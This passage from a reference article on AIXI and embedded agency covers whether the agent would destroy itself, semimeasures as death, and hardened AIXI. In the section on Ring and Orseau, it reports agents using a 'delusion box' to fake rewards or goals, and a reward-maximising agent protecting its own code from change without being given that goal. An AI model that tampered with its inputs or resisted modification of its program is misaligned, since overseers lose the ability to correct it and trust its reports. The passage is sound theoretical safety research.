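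Xia's other proposal is supervised tampering. Engineers hold a magnet to one of AIXI's fuses and let it observe that its right arm slows down. After enough of these barely safe experiments, Xia expects AIXI to have an accurate model of its hardware. Rob answers this proposal together with the punishments, but most of his answer applies only to the latter. The magnet slows the arm whether or not anyone is watching, and a slow arm reduces AIXI's reward without a trainer's help. AIXI learns something true about its hardware, so it will not later discover that it was tricked. Wyeth later relied on this kind of training in his repair of AIXI, which changes how the agent treats actions it did not choose.

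### Learning from other machines

Several readers of *The Problem with AIXI* tried to show that AIXI could learn about the anvil from losses it would survive. One imagined an agent running on machines in different cities, all sharing their data. If something destroys the machine in New York, the agent can no longer see or affect anything there. After losing a few machines this way, the agent might reasonably be careful with the last one.

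Another reader imagined several AIXI*tl* agents in a room with mirrors and cameras, each able to read the others' percepts through a cable. The experimenter drops an anvil on one machine, and the rest receive garbage from its cable. The reader suggested that the shortest program for everything the survivors have seen would compute all the machines in the same way, including their own, and that the survivors would therefore avoid anvils.

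A third reader imagined AIXI finding a large computer whose outputs always match its own. AIXI could make a trivial change to the computer, see its own influence on the world change, and conclude that the computer carries out its actions. Bensinger found this scenario reasonable but answered that AIXI would still regard the computer as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot, and that an agent would experiment more freely on a useful toy than on itself. The reader replied that AIXI would have enough reason to be careful with a tool if losing it meant that its actions no longer affected its percepts.

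Wyeth goes further and suggests that an approximation of AIXI might work out that the hardware is running an AIXI approximation pursuing the same reward signal. It would then have reason to defend the hardware as an ally, without identifying with it.

In the dialogue, Rob doubts that even an agent that valued its influence on the world would preserve itself. It might believe that it could still act after destroying its body, perhaps more effectively. For example, it might expect to lift heavier objects by telepathy once its clumsy robot arm was gone. Rob compares this with people who accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind but think that complete brain damage frees it. One reader objected that AIXI would also consider the opposite hypothesis, that smashing the computer makes it harder to steer the future. The reader argued that if people are more confident in an afterlife than their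 evidence justifies, AIXI should weigh the same evidence better than they do.

Much of this disagreement is about which programs are shorter. Bensinger holds that for every program that realistically predicts the agent's destruction, there is a shorter one that matches it on everything so far and then predicts something unrealistic. A reader thought the realistic program would be shorter, because a program that exempts one lump of matter from the laws that apply to all the rest has to specify that lump.

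Both views may be right, because they concern different predictions. AIXI can observe motors, cables and cameras breaking, so it should expect its own to break like any others. But its history contains no example of the input it receives after its own last camera breaks. The programs AIXI uses to predict its input must still predict something at that point, or stop, and evidence about other machines constrains those predictions much less than it constrains predictions about whether parts will break.

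### Why a fatal act might look worth testing

AIXI's class of hypotheses is so large that it certainly contains programs in which a falling anvil brings a reward. Their effect on AIXI's choices depends on their weight. A reader of *AIXI and Existential Despair* suggested that such strange hypotheses should cancel out, because for every program that adds some reward after an odd action, there is an equally short one that subtracts the same amount. The post allows for this possibility but calls it outlandishly unlikely that everything would cancel.

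In the anvil example, a simpler obstacle to cancelling is that the reward scale has a top and a bottom. An agent that earns 1 per step on a scale from 0 to 10 can gain 9 per step but lose only 1. If it gives a 1% probability to the jackpot and another 1% to zeros forever, releasing the anvil is still worth about 1,079, more than 1,000.

But if the agent already receives a reward of 9 per step, leaving the anvil alone is worth 9,000. Releasing it is worth only 0.98 × 8,991 + 0.01 × 9,990, or about 8,911, so the agent leaves it alone. Designers could therefore make fatal experiments less attractive by setting the reward for ordinary work near the top of the scale, but they would then have little room to reward anything better.

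The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence if the measure uses a different universal prior from AIXI's. The shortest programs that fit AIXI's experience might reward falling anvils on one machine, but follow every falling anvil with the lowest reward forever on another. Each machine defines a different AIXI, and Yudkowsky's prediction does not specify which one it is about.

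His "at some point" also depends on AIXI continuing to experiment. But another of the anonymous researchers pointed out that agents of this type eventually stop exploring. An AIXI that had settled into a high-reward routine might never release the anvil. Agents that explore more would be in greater danger. If an agent acts at random with some fixed probability at every step, and an anvil stays within its reach, it will eventually release the anvil no matter how well it understands what will happen.

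### Traps that any learner faces

An agent that crushes its own computer cannot recover or learn from the act. Nobody disputes this, but there is disagreement about whether it counts against AIXI in particular. Yudkowsky commented that AIXI is ignorant of itself and that its mathematics assumes an agent can always recover what it loses. AIXI's formula does not assume that losses are recoverable, though some theorems about learning agents do.

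A reader of the comment asked whether this meant that AIXI could not learn to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes crates around a warehouse and a crate in a corner is stuck for good, without restarting the level. AIXI could learn to avoid getting crates stuck after seeing it happen a few times, whether to its own crates or another player's. It would fail only if the first crate it ever pushed into a corner was the one that mattered.

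Every learner has this problem. Hutter's two worlds, in which the same first action has opposite effects, are an example. One of the anonymous researchers applied the point to the anvil, arguing that any learner, including a human, might drop an anvil on itself before learning that this is bad, and that knowing its own algorithm would not help.

In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger replied by distinguishing two kinds of error. A newborn might drop an anvil on its head because it has never seen anything dangerous happen to anyone, an error that more data would correct. A dualist might do it because of an assumption it held before it saw anything. He argued that AIXI is like the dualist, with an error in its prior that more or better data would not remove.

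An agent might destroy itself because it has no evidence of a danger, or because it doesn't know that it is a physical machine. Suppose an agent is alone in a sealed room with a red button that blows up the room, and it has no evidence about what the button does. Even an agent with perfect knowledge of its own circuits would have no more reason than AIXI to leave the button alone. Now suppose instead that the agent has watched a hundred machines of its own design stop working when anvils fell on them, and there is an anvil above its computer. An agent that knows it is a machine of this kind has enough evidence to predict what the anvil would do to it, so if AIXI releases the anvil, the cause is its lack of self-knowledge.

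Only cases like the second one support the claim that AIXI needs to understand itself, and AIXI has more evidence in those cases than in any others.

### Staying alive without a theory of oneself

Hutter does not think that AIXI would drop an anvil on its head. According to Wyeth, who discussed it with him, Hutter points out that humans believed in a soul separate from the body for much of their history and mostly got along fine. Wyeth reports elsewhere that Hutter compares AIXI to a person writing, who can see her own hand holding the pen. AIXI could likewise watch its actions through its own camera and form a model of its hardware, except possibly the part that produces the actions.

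Readers of the dialogue added that people who believe in heaven still wear helmets and go to hospital when ill. Rob replied that humans at least have death among their hypotheses. Another reader replied that AIXI's structure prevents it from believing anything other than dualism.

The human example shows that an agent can be wrong about what it is and survive, but not that its reasoning kept it alive. People are afraid of heights whatever they believe about the soul, and one reader noted that most religions that promise a heaven also forbid suicide. Children are also protected by their parents. When Bensinger cited humans' not dropping anvils on their own heads as a sign that better reasoning than AIXI's is possible, a parent replied that his children would long since have been maimed or killed by that kind of mistake if nobody had been watching them. AIXI starts with none of these protections,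 but its designers could supply some.

Much simpler things also protect themselves. A reader mentioned animals, and trains that brake automatically at high speed. The brake works without any model of the train. Evolution or an engineer selected the response in advance, so it protects against past dangers or those the engineer anticipated. For example, a brake that responds to speed will not stop a slow train from rolling onto a broken bridge.

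Bensinger replied similarly to a reader who thought that AIXI needed only something like pain. He pointed out that pain does not stop people from texting while driving or eating too many cookies. He argued that an AI that depended on such safeguards would need a lot of supervision, which would limit its ability to outperform humans. That may be acceptable for a machine with a narrow job in a familiar place. The reader also thought that a suicidal AIXI would merely waste money, since an advanced AI would probably need a large server farm and might only ever drop the anvil on a remote-controlled body, and survive. Bensinger agreed about the body, but added that an AI that could not perceive most of its own hardware would have even more trouble preserving itself.

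### Patching the beliefs

Xia also suggests a way to change what AIXI believes about its destruction without giving it any understanding of itself. The programmers could delete every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after a sign of imminent death. Rob asks how they would write this down, since they would have to specify in advance every sequence of webcam images that might come just before AIXI's destruction.

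Xia next suggests starting AIXI in a simulated hell. It would then remember a terrible existence from before it had a body, and expect to return there if it lost the body. Rob replies that if the fear is so strong that AIXI never tests it, the fear may spread to harmless things and distort AIXI's other beliefs. If AIXI does test it, he says, the evidence will lead to the correct conclusion that some humans once kept it in an unpleasant simulation, which is irrelevant to the danger from anvils.

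These are good objections to the particular patches, but they don't show that every patch would fail. Rob's alternative, giving the agent bridge hypotheses, was only a sketch. Xia asks whether it might have worse flaws that nobody has noticed yet. Rob calls this a completely reasonable worry, but says that such flaws wouldn't make AIXI any less flawed.

### Existential despair

*AIXI and Existential Despair* makes a more general case for reflection. It puts the agent's computer in an indestructible box, so an anvil can't destroy it. One wire carries percepts into the box and another carries actions out. The agent can work out the laws and initial state of the universe.

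Two programs then predict its percepts perfectly. The first puts the agent's actions on the output wire and computes everything else from physics. The second ignores the agent's actions and simulates the whole universe, including the computer in the box, which produces the right signals on the output wire anyway. Both programs have to specify the location of the input wire, but only the first also has to specify the location of the output wire. The post gives an estimate of 10,000 extra bits for this, and describes even that as optimistic. The second program therefore gets almost all the weight, and in it the agent's actions have no effect.

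An agent that was certain of this program would have no reason to prefer one action to another. The AIXI-like agent's choices therefore depend on less likely programs in which its actions do matter, and many of these are absurd and much shorter than the correct one. In the post's example, the agent's actions do nothing unless they spell out a particular string of bits, in which case it receives a large reward. The agent tries the string, gets nothing, and moves on to another.

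An approximation of AIXI might escape this because of its limitations. It cannot fully simulate its computer, so it can confirm only a few of the signals that the physical simulation predicts, whereas it can easily check that its actions match the signals on the wire. But the post warns against relying on an AI's failure to realise something. If the agent could watch its own circuits, it would see the signals forming before they reached the wire. The program that attributes the signals to its actions would then lose most of its advantage, so better information about its hardware would make the agent behave worse. The post concludes that progress on reflection is "probably necessary" for an agent to behave coherently in the physical world, not only to survive.

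In the comments, Wyeth objected that AIXI's environment programs receive its actions as input, so the actions themselves incur no complexity penalty. He therefore thinks the argument applies mainly to agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts, or to cases where something interferes with the actions. He also argues that as long as AIXI has full control of its actions, it can ignore the possibility that the environment is computing them, because this possibility should cancel out when AIXI compares expected rewards.

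Neither objection fully refutes the post. A program may be given the actions and still need many bits to specify where they go in the simulated universe. The post also accepts that a program that ignores the actions has no influence on the choice, and its argument is about the absurd programs that remain. But the argument can apply only to approximations of AIXI, because no program can simulate a computer that runs AIXI itself. The post acknowledges that an approximation's behaviour would depend on how it approximates AIXI.

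### The missing proof

Wyeth writes that he has never seen anyone argue the anvil problem very rigorously. He agrees that we cannot assume AIXI would learn to protect itself, but points out that this does not prove it would destroy itself. He also thinks it reasonable to expect some defective behaviour from an agent that is wrong about its own situation.

Some critics of AIXI make weaker claims than Yudkowsky did. In the discussion under *failures of an embodied aixi*, the post that introduced the Botworld games, Soares says his concerns are mostly of the form "this model doesn't quite capture what I'm looking for". He adds that building better and better approximations of AIXI would not be enough to create a general AI. Neither statement implies that an AIXI-like agent would destroy itself.

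In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter set out to formalise AIXI's "commonly asserted failures" and prove that they occur. They concentrate on a variant that predicts actions and percepts together as one sequence, so a proof about the variant does not automatically apply to the original agent. Proving Yudkowsky's prediction for AIXI itself would require fixing a universal machine, a reward scale and a body of experience, then showing that the probability AIXI assigns to a lasting loss stays too low to deter it. In the example with 1,000 steps, that probability would have to stay below about 8%, even after AIXI has observed anvils crushing other machines.

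## How an agent can represent its own death

Critics' claim that AIXI cannot conceive of its own death is false if taken literally, because AIXI's prior includes programs that print percepts for a while and then never print another. In 2016, Hutter and colleagues proposed treating the probability of such an ending as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying.

### Missing probability

Suppose an agent is about to see either a green light or a red one. Programs with 60% of the weight print green next, and programs with 30% print red. Programs with the other 10% print nothing more. Some of these have halted, and others will run forever without reaching their next print instruction, like a program that has to find the largest prime number first.

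The probabilities of the two percepts add up to only 0.9. A probability assignment that allows such gaps is a semimeasure: the probability of a history must be at least the sum of the probabilities of its possible continuations, but it can be larger. If ν is the semimeasure, *h* the history so far and *a* the agent's next action, the missing part is

$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid h, a),$$

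where the sum runs over every percept *e* that could come next. In the example it is 0.1.

The gaps came into the theory because the programs that stop printing could not all be removed. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no general method can recognise them, so a universal prior that a program can approximate from below has to include them.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpreted the gaps in a semimeasure as probabilities of death. They define an agent as dying at a given time if the environment produces no percept at that time. A policy specifies actions only for histories that end in a percept, so without a new percept there is no next action. Semimeasures can represent any sequence of death risks, such as 1% today and 5% tomorrow.

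They compared this with another natural definition, in which death is a state that the agent can never leave and in which it receives the same percept forever, whatever it does. Martin and colleagues proved that replacing each gap in any environment with a chance of the same size of entering such a state, with a reward of 0 at every step, leaves the value of every policy unchanged. The two environments differ only after death, when the agent receives no rewards in one and only rewards of 0 in the other, so the total is the same.

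An agent can therefore take death into account without explicitly representing it. In the earlier anvil example, the 8% that deters the agent could come from programs that stop just as well as from programs that print zeros.

### When death is the best option

Because death has an implicit reward of 0, subtracting the same amount from every other reward can, oddly, make an agent prefer to die. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.5 in each of its ten remaining steps. Staying alive is worth 5 and dying is worth 0, so it stays alive. If we subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −5 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die.

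In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which option is best, because every option loses the same amount. If the agent can die, the subtraction can change which option is best, because a dead agent receives no more rewards and options that lead to an earlier death therefore lose less.

Martin and colleagues proved two theorems about an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative and such a fatal action is available, the agent takes one.

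The theorems cover only certain death, but a smaller shift in rewards can change whether an agent takes a risk. Suppose the agent with ten steps left can toss a coin. Tails kills it at once, and heads raises its reward from 0.5 to 0.9 a step. The toss is worth half of 9, or 4.5, and declining it is worth 5, so the agent declines. If the designers subtract 0.4 from every reward, the toss is worth 2.5 and declining it is worth only 1. The agent now tosses the coin, although none of its rewards is negative.

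Designers can prevent this by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with those of the other states. In the first example, death would then give a reward of −1 per step, or −10 in total, so the agent would again prefer to live for a total of −5.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safeguard. An agent with only negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was able to, and might do so before it could improve itself into something dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a risk and that giving it a safe way to die would be hard. Their theorem also assumes the agent knows which action is fatal, and a learning agent cannot find that out by trial and error.

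### Why survival breeds confidence

AIXI has to estimate the danger from its history, which contains only steps that it survived. Suppose it starts with equal odds on two hypotheses that differ only about the danger. Under the first it is safe, and under the second it has a 10% chance of dying at every step. The chance of surviving ten steps under the second hypothesis is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. After surviving ten steps, the agent therefore gives the safe hypothesis a probability of 1/(1 + 0.35), or about 74%. After thirty steps, the probability is about 96%.

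Martin and colleagues proved a general version. Every risky environment has a safe counterpart, which rescales the probabilities of the percepts at each step so that they add up to 1. If AIXI's class includes both, surviving a step with some risk of death always moves weight from the risky environment to the safe one. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky one, and the agent cannot learn from that. If the true environment is computable and the agent keeps surviving, its estimate of the danger tends to zero, however great the real danger is.

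The agent's reasoning in the example is correct, though it looks faulty. If a thousand such agents start in safe worlds and a thousand in risky ones, all of the first thousand and about 349 of the second will still be running after ten steps, so 74% of the survivors will be in safe worlds. The survivors in risky worlds are overconfident, since they estimate a 2.6% chance of dying at the next step when the true chance is 10%. But any agent with the same prior and evidence would make the same estimate, even if it understood its own hardware perfectly.

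The more serious difficulty is that watching other machines doesn't help AIXI tell a risky environment from its safe counterpart. Both can predict the sight of a crushed neighbour equally well, and differ only in whether AIXI's own percepts might stop.

However, according to the same paper, AIXI can learn "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". In the paper's example, one action is safe and another, jumping off a cliff, is certain death. AIXI never jumps, so it never survives a risk that would lead it to shift weight from the environment in which the jump is fatal to the one in which it is safe.

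This is partly encouraging for an agent under an anvil. If its ordinary work carries no risk, years of that work would not weaken its suspicion that releasing the anvil is fatal. But the cliff example assumes that AIXI avoids the cliff from the start. The agent's suspicion must likewise be strong enough to deter it the first time it has the chance to release the anvil.

### Are programs that stop too complex?

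Bensinger argues that it would not be strong enough. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia, AIXI's defender, points out that AIXI ignores all rewards after its horizon, which is "as good as being dead". Rob replies that the programmer sets the horizon in advance, whereas a disaster can destroy the machine at any time.

Xia then proposes adding a special symbol for death to the programs' outputs, or adding programs that halt. Rob answers that a machine that can print 0, print 1 or halt is more complicated than one that can only print 0 or 1. As before, he holds that a simpler program would match AIXI's history and predict more 0s and 1s. For AIXI, predicting that a long series of numbers will end would be like predicting that the next item won't be a number at all.

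Xia's addition is unnecessary because the class of programs AIXI considers already includes some that stop printing percepts. Wyeth objects that Bensinger's discussion overlooks programs that print finitely many percepts and then run forever without printing another, which requires no special symbol. Suppose a program simulates a laboratory, and for each percept searches the simulated room for a camera and prints what it shows. Once an anvil has crushed the camera, the search never ends, so the program prints nothing more. This program needs no rule about death, and it would take an extra instruction to make it print a black image instead.

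Rob's claim also cannot hold for every universal machine, because on some of them the shortest program is one that stops. The claim is more plausible when the ending doesn't follow from the rest of the program. For example, a program that stops after exactly 1,000,003 percepts has to contain that number or a way to compute it.

Even if Rob is right that simpler rivals always exist, his conclusion depends on how much simpler they are. Some programs stop when the anvil falls and others continue. If there are equally many of each and those that stop are three bits longer, they have about 11% of the weight, which is enough to keep the agent with 1,000 steps left from releasing the anvil. If they are four bits longer, they have about 6%, which is too little. Neither side has estimated the difference in length for a realistic history.

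Xia also gets Rob to accept that a learner that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 may well expect 2 and then zeros forever. She suggests that AIXI could treat death the same way, as a series that falls to zero. Rob replies that the history of a machine standing at a cliff doesn't have such a clear pattern. In its experience, zeros have always eventually been followed by a 1, and punishments have always ended. He compares AIXI to someone who has had a run of strange accidents with a toaster and has to estimate the probability that making toast will end the universe.

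This argument from experience is better than the one from complexity, and the theorem about safe counterparts supports it for dangers the agent has already survived. The argument does not apply to a hypothesis in which percepts stop only when the anvil falls, because the agent's history contains no evidence against that hypothesis.

### The value of a history that ends

A hypothesis about death is useful to an agent only if death also affects its valuations. Whether it does depends on which definition of AIXI one uses. Wyeth points out that Hutter's older definition of value does assume that percepts continue, while the recursive definition in more recent work allows them to end. He therefore thinks Dewey's criticism that AIXI takes its own future choices for granted may be outdated rather than mistaken.

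The formula in the first section of this reference has the older form. It adds up the weights of programs that print a percept in every cycle up to the horizon, so a program that stops earlier contributes nothing, and even the rewards it produced before stopping are left out. Suppose the horizon is ten cycles. One button gives a reward of 1 in each of the first nine cycles, after which the percepts stop, and another gives 0.1 in all ten. The older formula values the first button at 0 and the second at 1. The recursive definition counts each reward as it arrives, so it values the first button at 9.

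The older formula wipes out even the rewards that came before death, so it does not make an agent indifferent to dying. An agent would be indifferent if its designers used Solomonoff's normalisation to fill the gaps, which roughly means ignoring the programs that have stopped and rescaling the weights of the rest. If programs with 90% of the weight stopped when the anvil fell and the other 10% predicted a large reward, the agent would be certain of getting that reward.

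The recursive definition addresses only part of Dewey's criticism. It allows the percepts to end, but still assumes that AIXI will choose the best action for as long as they continue.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the gaps represent death. They wanted to extend AIXI to goals other than reward by assigning a utility to each possible history, so they had to decide what a history is worth if it breaks off. If the gap is a chance of death, the history ends there, and the designers must assign a utility to the shortened history. But a gap may mean only that some programs have failed to make a prediction, in which case the world continues and the agent knows nothing about how.

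To model this ignorance, they replace the semimeasure with a whole set of ordinary probability distributions, each of which shares out the missing probability among the possible continuations in a different way. The agent then values a policy by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives. (The mathematical tool for this is the Choquet integral, an extension of the ordinary average to probabilities that do not add up.)

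If rewards are never negative and 0 is among the possible rewards, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, which is worth the same as death, so both readings give the recursive value. The readings give different values when 0 is not a possible reward. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time has a 50% chance of ending the percepts before the reward arrives. The agent discounts rewards by half at every step, so the first counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4 and so on. If the end of the percepts means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent should choose action 1.

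If the missing probability means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step, since the environment gives only rewards of 1 or 2. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, which is the 1 that action 1 would have given plus 1/3 for the steps at which the agent still receives 2, so the agent should take the risk. The right choice therefore depends on what the missing probability means, even when the environment and rewards are the same.

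Reading gaps as ignorance also stops the subtraction of a constant from every reward from changing the agent's choice. In the ten-step example, with rewards between 0 and 1, staying alive is worth 5 and the worst continuation after a gap is worth 0. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, these values become −5 and −10, so the agent still prefers to stay alive. But under this reading it is avoiding an imagined run of the lowest possible rewards, and its calculation doesn't include its own death.

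Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that gaps tend to coincide with a chance of death, and they concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. One advantage of their method is that a program can approximate the resulting values from below if utilities are never negative and meet some technical conditions. This is not always possible when gaps are treated as death. They describe their analysis as exploratory and leave open whether another way of filling the gaps would be better.

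### An end without a cause

An agent can predict that its percepts will stop without representing what happens to the machine it runs on. The delivery robot's computer sits in a cabinet and receives camera images and rewards through a cable. If someone cuts the cable, the percepts stop and the robot is dead by Martin and colleagues' definition, although its computer is still running. If a power cut stops the computer for a weekend and it then resumes from its saved memory, the next percept follows the last one and the robot has not died by the same definition. If a fault destroys the part that chooses actions while the camera keeps recording, there is no gap in the percepts for a semimeasure to represent.

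Yudkowsky's anvil comment is about the last case. Semimeasures let AIXI expect its observations to end and connect that end with a falling anvil, but they don't let it represent the anvil as interfering with its reasoning. This limitation matters most when the machine survives the damage but may no longer carry out the actions AIXI computes.

### Code that the environment can rewrite

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau took a more direct approach by putting the agent's program inside the environment, where other things can read and overwrite it. At each step, the agent outputs an action and a proposal for its own next program. The environment returns an observation and the program that will actually run next, which may differ from the one the agent proposed.

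This changes the faulty part of AIXI's planning formula, which takes the agent's own later choices for granted. Ring and Orseau's agent instead works out what the returned program would do, whether or not those actions are good. If it expects a falling anvil to replace its program with one that always outputs 0, it can calculate how badly that program would do and avoid the anvil for that reason.

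They compared four agents, which differ in what they try to maximise:

- A reinforcement-learning agent maximises its reward.
- A goal-seeking agent tries to reach a fixed goal, the sooner the better.
- A prediction-seeking agent tries to predict as many of its observations as it can.
- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can.

Each agent also has access to a "delusion box", a device that can alter observations before the agent receives them. The box stands for any shortcut a machine might use to interfere with its own inputs, such as rewiring its reward signal. Ring and Orseau first considered agents whose programs could not change. The reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to show the maximum reward. If it would otherwise expect an average reward of 0.5, it does so by the time it is about 67% sure that the box exists. The goal-seeking agent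 uses the box to fake reaching its goal, and the prediction-seeking agent uses it to make its observations monotonous. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because the agent learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

An agent that already receives the maximum reward can still lose it if its program can change. Ring and Orseau compared the other four agents with a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original program. In a simplified case, the environment can replace the reinforcement-learning agent only with a simpleton that sets the box to show no reward. The original agent gets the maximum reward for exactly as long as its program stays intact. If it knows its environment, it therefore behaves just like the survival agent and protects its code, although nobody gave it self-preservation as a goal.

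The prediction-seeking agent has a similar reason to protect its code, but it can't see approaching dangers while it uses the box. If it looks at the world to stay safe, it makes prediction errors. The goal-seeking agent has much the same conflict, and might look for a safe place before deceiving itself. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, since a simpleton would learn nothing, but it keeps exploring because survival alone doesn't satisfy it. Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI.

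The survival agent, by contrast, may stop exploring altogether. Suppose whenever it takes a certain action, the environment deletes its program for one step and then restores it. After enough deletions, the agent never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless.

These results are less firm than the theorems about semimeasures. Ring and Orseau call most of them "statements" backed by "arguments", and several concern agents that already know their environment. Their agents are also given a good deal of self-knowledge. Every observation includes the agent's current program, so the agent never has to work out which object in the world is its own code. The program runs on an infinitely fast computer outside the environment, so although the agent can lose its code, nothing in the environment can damage the computer.

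### An agent that its environment runs

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring removed the outside device as well. The environment runs the agent's program, so the agent has only as much time and memory as the environment provides, and anything in the environment may alter the program. Orseau and Ring define the best agent from the point of view of its designers, who have a probability distribution over environments and a utility function over what might happen. The best agent is the program, among all those up to a certain length, with the highest expected utility if the designers start it running in the world.

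This definition covers all the cases that cause trouble for AIXI. A program that drops an anvil on its own computer scores badly if the designers wanted it to keep working, and so does one that overheats or thinks too slowly. It needs no theory of death, since an agent's destruction is one more event that affects the score.

The objection is that a definition this general assumes too little to explain intelligence. It ranks programs by their results without specifying how the best one works. That program might contain a detailed model of its own hardware, or it might be a list of reflexes that happen to suit the world the designers expect. If the designers were certain that the world would reward one fixed series of actions, a program that only output that series would count as the best possible agent.

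A reader of Yudkowsky's anvil comment made a more modest suggestion to build a sense of self into AIXI*tl*'s prior, so that it expects no further reward if certain parts of the physical world are destroyed. Wyeth replied that Orseau and Ring's framework might express this, but the result would no longer look much like AIXI*tl*. Someone would also have to specify mathematically which parts of the world the agent must preserve, and AIXI does not even start out with the laws of physics.

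## Learning that physical damage changes one's own actions

People learned that thinking is a physical process partly by putting electrodes into brains and watching behaviour change. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could make the same discovery about itself. They eventually realised they were using slightly different definitions of AIXI. The definitions are equivalent as long as AIXI performs every action it computes, but differ once something has interfered with its actions.

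### Actions the agent did not choose

Suppose the delivery robot's program computes "ramp" and stores it in memory. A stray current changes the stored value to "stairs", so the robot takes the stairs and records "stairs" in its log. This is action corruption, interference that makes an agent perform a different action from the one it computed. The robot now has an off-policy history, meaning one that contains an action its policy would not have chosen.

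The difficulty arises when the interference changes the agent's choice before the agent records it. If a faulty wire to the wheels had caused the detour, the log would still contain "ramp". AIXI could then learn about the wire like any other part of its environment, because it would see that "ramp" sometimes leads to the stairs. The same applies to the damaged chip that swaps left and right, which an anonymous researcher used to defend AIXI.

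AIXI's definition does not specify what it should do after that. AIXI is the policy with the highest expected total reward, and a policy's actions on histories it never produces don't affect that total. Wyeth and Hutter note that an optimal policy may technically ignore the planning formula on such histories. Determining how AIXI would react to an electrode therefore requires extending the definition.

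The usual extension applies the planning formula anyway and treats the recorded actions as AIXI's own. Wyeth compares this to AIXI watching a friend play a video game badly. AIXI sees both the screen and the buttons the friend presses, and then the friend hands over the controller. AIXI has learned a lot about what the buttons do, but it has learned nothing about the game from the friend's choice of buttons, because a bad player can press anything in any game.

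AIXI's environment programs predict only percepts, so no action, however odd, is evidence against any of them. If an electrode made AIXI choose badly whenever the current was on, none of AIXI's hypotheses could explain the pattern.

### A robot that keeps going back

Wyeth illustrates the problem with an example Samuel Alexander suggested, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms can flip bits in the robot's memory and make it misbehave. Bodmann, Saveriano and colleagues (2024) studied such errors on real hardware in *Neutrons Sensitivity of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies on EdgeAI Accelerators*. They put a small Google AI chip in a neutron beam while it ran three reinforcement-learning models, and measured how the radiation corrupted the results. The total exposure was equivalent to more than five million years at natural levels.

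Suppose the robot has two routes to its work. The safe route gives a reward of 6. The short route goes through a radioactive room, where the robot has to choose between going straight on and turning. Going straight gives 10, but turning takes it into a pile of debris, and the trip then ends with −30. Half the time, the radiation flips the robot's choice before the log records it. The true value of the short route is therefore

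$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-30) = -10.$$

After 20 trips by the short route, with its choice flipped on ten of them, ordinary AIXI's log contains ten cases of "straight" followed by 10 and ten cases of "turn" followed by −30. AIXI correctly concludes that going straight is good and turning is bad. But it plans on the assumption that it will choose the best action in the room, so it values the short route at 10 and prefers it to the safe one. It keeps going back through the radiation, "planning to 'just behave properly' this time", as Wyeth puts it, even though it has lost 200 points over those 20 trips and the safe route would have earned it 120.

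More experience doesn't help. Each crash is further evidence that turning is a bad idea, but AIXI never meant to turn.

### The same mistake in ordinary learning programs

Practical reinforcement-learning programs can fail in the same way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests this in a small grid world with a gold coin worth 50 points and a flask of whisky worth 5. If the agent drinks the whisky on its way to the gold, about nine in ten of its later moves are random, so it takes much longer to reach the coin.

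The same learning system, Rainbow, was trained with two update rules. The first, Q-learning, estimates a situation's value from the best action available in it. This estimate is based on the agent walking straight to the gold after drinking the whisky, so the agent drinks. The second, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, including random actions, and the agent trained with it learned to avoid the whisky.

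Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved that if an agent's values satisfy the equation behind Q-learning, it follows the policy that would be best if nothing modified its actions, even when something does. Such an agent will not detect or avoid damage to itself. The equation assumes that the agent will take the best action at each later step, and AIXI's planning formula makes the same assumption.

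Langlois and Everitt also point out that Q-learning will learn to avoid the whisky if the agent observes the action it chose before the modification, because the modification then becomes part of how the environment behaves. This works only if the modification depends on the action chosen in that situation, so it would fail if, for instance, a supervisor read the agent's whole policy and intervened because of something the agent would do in a different situation.

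### Recomputing the past

The radiation robot cannot look up the action it chose, because radiation changed the action before it reached the log. But the robot can work out its original choice again. Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI does this at every step, and Wyeth now calls that version "hardened AIXI", after the hardening of electronics against radiation.

Hardened AIXI begins with an empty history and computes the first action that AIXI would choose, *a*\*₁. It takes the first percept, *e*₁, from memory and computes what AIXI would do after *a*\*₁ and *e*₁. This gives *a*\*₂. It continues in the same way up to the present:

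$$a^*_t := \pi(a^*_1 e_1 a^*_2 e_2 \dots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1}),$$

where π is AIXI's policy. Its next action is then *a*\*ₜ. The recorded actions do not appear anywhere in the calculation, so the agent in effect forgets what it did and remembers only what it perceived. AIXI has to break ties between equally good actions in some fixed way, or the recomputed past might not match the original choices.

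The recomputation takes roughly *t* times as long at step *t*, but it doesn't make AIXI any less computable.

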